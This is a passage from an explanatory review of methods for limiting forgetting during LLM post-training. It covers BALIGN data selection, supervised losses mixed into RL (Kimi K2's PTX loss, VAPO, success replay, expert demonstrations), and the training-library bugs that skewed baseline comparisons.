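Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, try to prevent the damage by leaving out the training examples most likely to cause it. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair of replies a risk score with three parts:

- **Reference margin:** how much the original model already favors one reply, measured by the average log-probability per token. If it favors the preferred reply, there is little to learn. If it strongly favors the rejected one, correcting it takes a large change.
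- **Length difference:** how many more tokens one reply has than the other, since a large difference can swamp the signal about quality.
- **Similarity to general data:** how much vocabulary the example shares with general benchmark data. The researchers expected distinctive examples to teach preferences with less interference.

To check the scores, they split Anthropic's public preference data into five groups by each score and trained a model on each group. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.08 points on general benchmarks when trained on the group with the smallest reference margins, and 3.48 points when trained on the group with the largest. Similarity did not predict forgetting, but models trained on the most distinctive examples learned preferences better.

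BALIGN then keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The table shows the results for Llama after DPO on harmlessness data. "Preference gain" is the increase in the share of test pairs where the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training data | General benchmark loss | Preference gain |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5 percent | 1.08 | 7.00 |
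| BALIGN's 5 percent | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Almost all of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. Training on a random sample cut forgetting by 4.34 points, and careful selection cut it by only another 0.15. Selection mattered much more for what the model learned, and training on the selected examples beat training on the full dataset. With Qwen2.5 7B, selection did more to prevent forgetting, reducing it from 0.70 points with a random sample to 0.13.

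Kim and colleagues tested only DPO, and their method does not transfer directly to PPO. The risk scores describe pairs of ranked replies, while a PPO model trains on replies it has just written. A PPO team could use the scores to filter the reward model's training data, but the scores would then be much less directly connected to forgetting. The result with random pairs suggests that a simpler step, for either DPO or PPO, is to check whether a shorter run would give nearly the same alignment with much less forgetting.

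## Supervised terms in reinforcement learning since 2025

Since 2025, several groups have brought a likelihood loss back into RL, mostly for models that reason through math and coding problems. InstructGPT's pretraining term was meant to preserve abilities GPT-3 already had, and the extra loss in Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a similar purpose. Most of the newer supervised terms instead help the model learn the task that RL is training. Some make more use of correct answers the model has found, while others train it on answers it rarely finds. Of the methods in this section, only ByteDance's VAPO uses PPO.

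### Kimi K2's "PTX loss"

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes an RL stage that trains mathematics, logic, coding, instruction following, safety and creative writing together. Moonshot was concerned that the model might forget valuable data and overfit to these tasks, so it added a likelihood loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to the RL objective. The report calls this term a PTX loss.

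The RL algorithm is not PPO. The model writes K replies to each problem x, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the K replies, π_old is the version of the model that wrote them, and τ sets how cautious the update is. The square is zero when a reply's log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so this value is the reply's target. If τ were 0.5, a reply that scored 0.5 above average would have a target log-ratio of 1, which means about 2.7 times its old probability. Since π_old is always a recent copy, this loss, like the one Moonshot later published for Kimi K2.5, has no fixed point of comparison. Only the PTX loss ties the model to something that stays the same throughout training.

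InstructGPT's pretraining loss used random passages from its pretraining corpus. Choosing samples by hand lets developers leave out text with habits they don't want, but it also changes what the loss does. Moonshot wanted the model to learn from the high-quality samples as well as avoid forgetting, so a higher score could come from new learning or better retention.

According to *Kimi K2*, the loss substantially improved generalization across a broader range of domains. The report gives no coefficient for the loss and no comparison with a run without it. The report is good evidence that a large lab found the loss practical at this scale, but it gives only weak evidence of how much the loss helped.

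*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to third-party notes, its post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, then RL on nine experts for different domains and levels of effort, then distillation from several teachers on the model's own outputs. Separate experts may reduce the risk that RL in one domain damages performance in another. The list of stages doesn't show whether the RL includes a PTX loss.

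### VAPO's loss on correct answers

When a problem is hard and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, most of what a model writes earns nothing. PPO makes the wrong answers less likely, but there are a great many wrong answers, and suppressing them one at a time is slow. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tried to get more out of the few correct ones. Their method is PPO with a value model and seven modifications, one of which is a likelihood loss on the correct answers the model has just sampled:

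$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \mu\,\frac{1}{\sum_{y\in T}|y|}\sum_{y\in T}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

T is the set of correct answers, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and the mixing coefficient μ is 0.1.

That coefficient looks small, but its effect depends on how often the model succeeds. The PPO loss averages over all sampled tokens, while the likelihood loss averages only over those in correct answers. If correct answers make up a share c of the tokens in a batch, then right after sampling the extra loss has the same gradient as adding μ/c to the advantage of each of their tokens:

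| Share of tokens in correct answers | Equivalent addition to the advantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 5.0 |

So the push is strongest when successes are rare, which is when Yue and colleagues most wanted it.

The extra loss also has no clip. VAPO's PPO term stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by 28 percent, but the likelihood loss keeps pushing it up for as long as training uses the batch. The likelihood loss also applies to every token of a correct answer, including detours and mistakes that did no harm. The value model is meant to distinguish such tokens from useful ones, so the PPO term can push a token's probability down while the likelihood loss pushes it up.

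The researchers started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested the trained model on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts. The full method scored 60, and the version without the likelihood loss scored 54. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about two problems per attempt. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, which suggests the gap isn't just noise, although there is only one figure for the version without the loss.

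Other modifications mattered more. Plain PPO scored 5, and VAPO without its preliminary training of the value model scored 11. The 6-point gain from the supervised loss was measured with six other modifications in place, so adding the loss to plain PPO might have done much less.

The ablation measures only mathematics, so it gives no information about forgetting. The loss trains the model on answers it has just written, so it probably does little damage to other abilities. In the MIT experiments, training only on the current model's correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. But this doesn't show that the loss protects old abilities.

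### Forgetting on a fixed set of prompts

VAPO trains on correct answers from the current batch and then discards them. Shen and colleagues store correct answers and train on them again later to counter the forgetting they found in long RL runs on a fixed set of prompts.

The cause is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm they used, where a question provides no training signal if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. (Their version has no KL penalty and doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.) A question the model has mastered therefore stops contributing, and updates for other questions can then make the model worse at it.

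Average accuracy hides this, so the researchers split it into two parts. Let m(q, t) be the model's chance of answering question q correctly at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) the highest value it has reached so far. Then

$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)\big], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]$$

and the net improvement is the gain minus the loss. A question that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5 has a gain of 0.7, a loss of 0.4 and a net improvement of 0.3. With a limited number of samples per question, the highest measured value will sometimes be a lucky one, which inflates both parts.

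To test whether the changing mix of questions caused the forgetting, the researchers saved the answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs and used them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained one model on the answers in the order GRPO had produced them and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of task and model. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled, and final accuracy was 53.2 and 57.0 percent, respectively. Because only the order differed, this is strong evidence that the sequence of data can cause forgetting without the RL loss.

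### Replaying stored successes

A real RL run can't shuffle answers it hasn't written yet, but it can revisit old ones. Shen and colleagues maximize

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \underset{(q,y^+)\sim\nu}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid q)\Big]$$

with λ = 0.1. Here y⁺ is a stored correct answer to question q, and ν is the distribution that training samples stored answers from. As with any log-likelihood loss, this minimizes a forward KL divergence, here from the model's past successes. It also avoids the importance weights that would otherwise be needed to reuse old samples in a policy gradient, and which make the gradient noisy.

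Easy questions produce the most correct answers, so sampling evenly from the store would mostly rehearse what the model does well anyway. Each question instead gets a weight of

$$(1-\tilde p)\times c$$

where p̃ is the share of right answers the last time GRPO tried the question. The factor c falls to 0 when training replays the question and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the data. A question with p̃ = 0.25 that training replayed half a pass ago has a weight of 0.375, against 0.05 for one with p̃ = 0.95 that it has never replayed. The scheme has a gap, since a question the model got entirely right last time has a weight of 0 until GRPO samples it again, even if the model has forgotten it in the meantime.

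The table compares GRPO with and without replay. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single answer is right, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: replay | Pass@64: GRPO | Pass@64: replay | Loss: GRPO | Loss: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
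| Cryptarithm | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.4 | 41.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 63.0 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

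Replay improved pass@64 in all eight settings and pass@1 in seven, though four of the pass@1 gains were under 2.5 points. Llama's pass@1 on coding fell slightly.

For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, replay reduced the peak gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but the model still came out ahead because it kept far more of that gain. It may have lost less partly because it had less to lose, but the 6-point difference in peak gain can't explain why it lost 13 fewer points.

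Replay produced its biggest improvement, on Cryptarithm, in a different way, by preventing learning from stopping. In these puzzles, letters stand for digits, and the solver must find the digits that make a sum correct. Plain GRPO scored 31.8 percent with one try and also with 64, so the model either solved a puzzle almost every time or never did. When that happens on the training puzzles too, no group contains both right and wrong answers, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Under plain GRPO, the share of training puzzles with any learning signal fell to zero, and progress largely stopped within 150 steps. By the researchers' own measure, plain GRPO had less unrecovered loss here than replay did.

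### Replay against a KL penalty

Shen and colleagues also compared replay with the usual KL penalty toward the starting model. In mathematics, the penalty limited the gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did at the same learning rate. At learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above, plain GRPO collapsed and the penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse, while runs with replay kept improving. InstructGPT's pretraining term had likewise allowed higher learning rates than plain PPO did.

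The penalty is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it pulls the model toward what it could do before RL began, so it can't protect an ability the model acquired during training. It also resists changes to both wrong and right answers. On coding, the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 tries, and the penalty preserved most of that ability.

Another possible fix is to compute advantages from a question's past rewards instead of only the current group's, so that an all-correct group still has some effect. This improved pass@1 on coding but left much more loss unrecovered than replay did.

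GRPO and GRPO with replay ran for the same number of steps, but each replay step also processed stored answers, so replay used more compute. The increase is fairly small because the answers already exist. The experiments use models of up to 8 billion parameters and test each one on the kind of problem it trained on, so they don't show whether replaying mathematics preserves other abilities, such as French.

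### Adding expert demonstrations

Replay can't help with a question the model has never answered correctly, because the store has nothing for it. Joint objectives fill the gap with solutions from a stronger model. In the simplest form, training maximizes

$$J_{\text{RL}} + \mu \underset{(x,y^*)\sim S}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log\pi(y^*\mid x)\big]$$

where S contains the same problems x that RL uses, each with an expert's solution y*. Certifiable Safe RLHF had a supervised term of the same form, but used it to hold a model near replies it had already learned. Here the point is to move the model toward solutions it wouldn't write.

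*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that combine supervised learning with reinforcement learning. SRFT computes both losses in every batch and sets their balance from the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. CHORD changes the balance over the course of training and also scales the loss token by token. HPT trains on the demonstration when all of the model's attempts fail, and uses GRPO otherwise.

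LUFFY, which also extends GRPO, treats the expert's solution as another sample. If seven of the model's answers are wrong and the expert's is right, the average reward of the eight is 1/8, so the expert's answer has an advantage of 7/8 before any rescaling. Without the expert's answer, all the advantages would be zero. LUFFY also replaces the model's probability π for an expert token with π/(π + λ). With λ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 has a gradient weight of 0.083, and one with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.090. With π itself, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.9, and the model would learn mostly from tokens it already expected. A plain log-likelihood loss gives every token a weight of 1, so it needs no such correction. In HPT's ablations, plain supervised training on the expert data did as well as RL on that data or better, so LUFFY's additional steps may not help much.

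Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested a much simpler combination. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and gave each one several kinds of further training on mathematics problems. In the combined version, a GRPO optimizer and a supervised optimizer each work out a step from the same weights θ, and the model takes the average:

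$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{RL}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Because the two optimizers keep separate Adam statistics, loss weights have almost no effect, and the balance between the two losses depends on how the method averages the optimizers' steps. This removes the need to choose γ but fixes the balance at one half.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the averaged version had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among methods that used one demonstration per problem. Its pass@1 was lower than that of RL alone or supervised training alone. On tests outside mathematics, it matched the original checkpoint, as RL alone did, while every method with a separate supervised stage lost 5 to 8 points.

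Bansal and colleagues suggest that the RL steps keep the model close to its starting distribution while the demonstrations teach it new reasoning. But the reduced forgetting may simply come from smaller supervised steps, since averaging halves them and lower learning rates also reduced forgetting in the Princeton experiments. Supervised training at half the learning rate would be a useful control.

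### Faulty baselines and the two-stage pipeline

Most papers on joint objectives claim better results than the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues found that many of these comparisons depended on software bugs.

The worse bug, which dated from September 2024, was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch is often too big for a GPU's memory, so training code splits it into microbatches and adds up their gradients before the optimizer takes a step. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in CPU memory to save GPU memory, only the first microbatch's gradient reached it. With eight microbatches, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the update.

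A smaller bug in OpenRLHF and other frameworks was that the code averaged the loss within each minibatch and then averaged those averages. If one minibatch has 100 reply tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller one counts nine times as much. The mistake is harmless in pretraining, where the code packs sequences to equal lengths, but replies vary in length.

The researchers fixed the bugs one at a time in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged six benchmarks:

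| Supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent implementation in verl | 53.8 |

The joint methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a different disadvantage, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used.

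With working software, the two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. The best published joint method, SRFT, had 53.2. On Llama 3.1 8B the margin was enormous, 43.7 against 21.5 for HPT. Llama knows less mathematics than Qwen to begin with, and the researchers point out that joint methods must teach it and refine it at the same time, with almost no reward to go on. After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Llama started RL by solving about 60 percent of the training problems. (Three of the five joint methods' Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt, which may exaggerate the gap.)

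A version of the two-stage pipeline with only 50 RL steps still averaged 55.6 on Qwen with about 55 percent of LUFFY's computation, so differences in compute don't explain the joint methods' lower scores either. But SRFT did better than the full pipeline on three tests of science and general knowledge, averaging 62.5 against 59.9.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes a model overconfident, which leaves RL with too few alternatives to explore. During fine-tuning, their method, CurioSFT, also trains the model to match a more slowly updated copy of itself, whose predictions are flattened by raising the temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.72 and 0.28. The flattening is stronger where the copy is already uncertain, as at the start of a new line of reasoning, and weaker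 where it is confident about a fact. CurioSFT followed by GRPO averaged 58.7 on mathematics, compared with 53.7 for ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Two joint methods, LUFFY and RL-PLUS, averaged 52.1 and 54.8.

That last figure seems to contradict the result with corrected software. Both projects used the same base model, the same training problems and 500 steps of GRPO, but their averages aren't directly comparable because they report very different scores on one benchmark, Minerva, even for the same LUFFY results. Leaving it out gives these averages over the other five:

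| Method | Reported by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 47.4 |
| LUFFY | Both | 52.6 |
| RL-PLUS | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 55.3 |
| SRFT | Limozin and colleagues | 55.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 54.0 |
| CurioSFT, then GRPO | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 59.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with corrected software, then GRPO | Limozin and colleagues | 59.6 |

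Ordinary fine-tuning, done correctly, did about as well as CurioSFT. Before RL, the ordinary fine-tuned model in the CurioSFT experiments averaged 49.1 on these five benchmarks, close to the 49.3 of the model trained with both bugs and well below the 54.6 of the corrected one. The same bugs could explain the low score, but so could a poor learning rate. This makes it hard to know how much of CurioSFT's 5-point advantage comes from preserving uncertainty. In both papers, a good two-stage pipeline beat the joint methods on mathematics.

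Neither paper tested a joint objective after proper supervised fine-tuning, which Limozin and colleagues acknowledge might bring further gains. Their result is therefore evidence against replacing the supervised stage with mixing, but it does not show whether a supervised term is useful in the RL stage that follows, where InstructGPT used its pretraining term.

### Why one purpose says little about another

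These methods differ on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries. With 16 samples, as in VAPO, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6 percent per visit, and without a success VAPO's likelihood loss has no correct answer to train on. Replay doesn't make the first success more likely, but it can reuse that answer in later updates. An expert demonstration provides a correct answer even if the model never finds one. InstructGPT's pretraining passages would be nearly useless here, since random web text is unlikely to contain the solution.

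The ranking could easily reverse if the goal were to protect reading comprehension or translation during RL on mathematics. Pretraining text exercises those abilities at least indirectly, while stored mathematics answers hardly exercise them. Losses of 5 to 8 points after supervised training on mathematics suggest that expert demonstrations can do harm. VAPO's 6-point gain on AIME is therefore no reason to expect its loss to reduce an alignment tax, nor does InstructGPT's recovery on SQuADv2 suggest that web text would help a model solve harder problems.

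A coefficient chosen for one purpose doesn't carry over to another. VAPO and successful-answer replay both use 0.1, but VAPO's loss weights each token more heavily as successes become rarer, while the strength of replay depends on how far the model has drifted from its old answers. A developer who wanted to improve mathematics and preserve general abilities might need two extra losses, with different data and separate coefficients. They would then have to test the model both on the problems it trained on and on abilities the training didn't cover.
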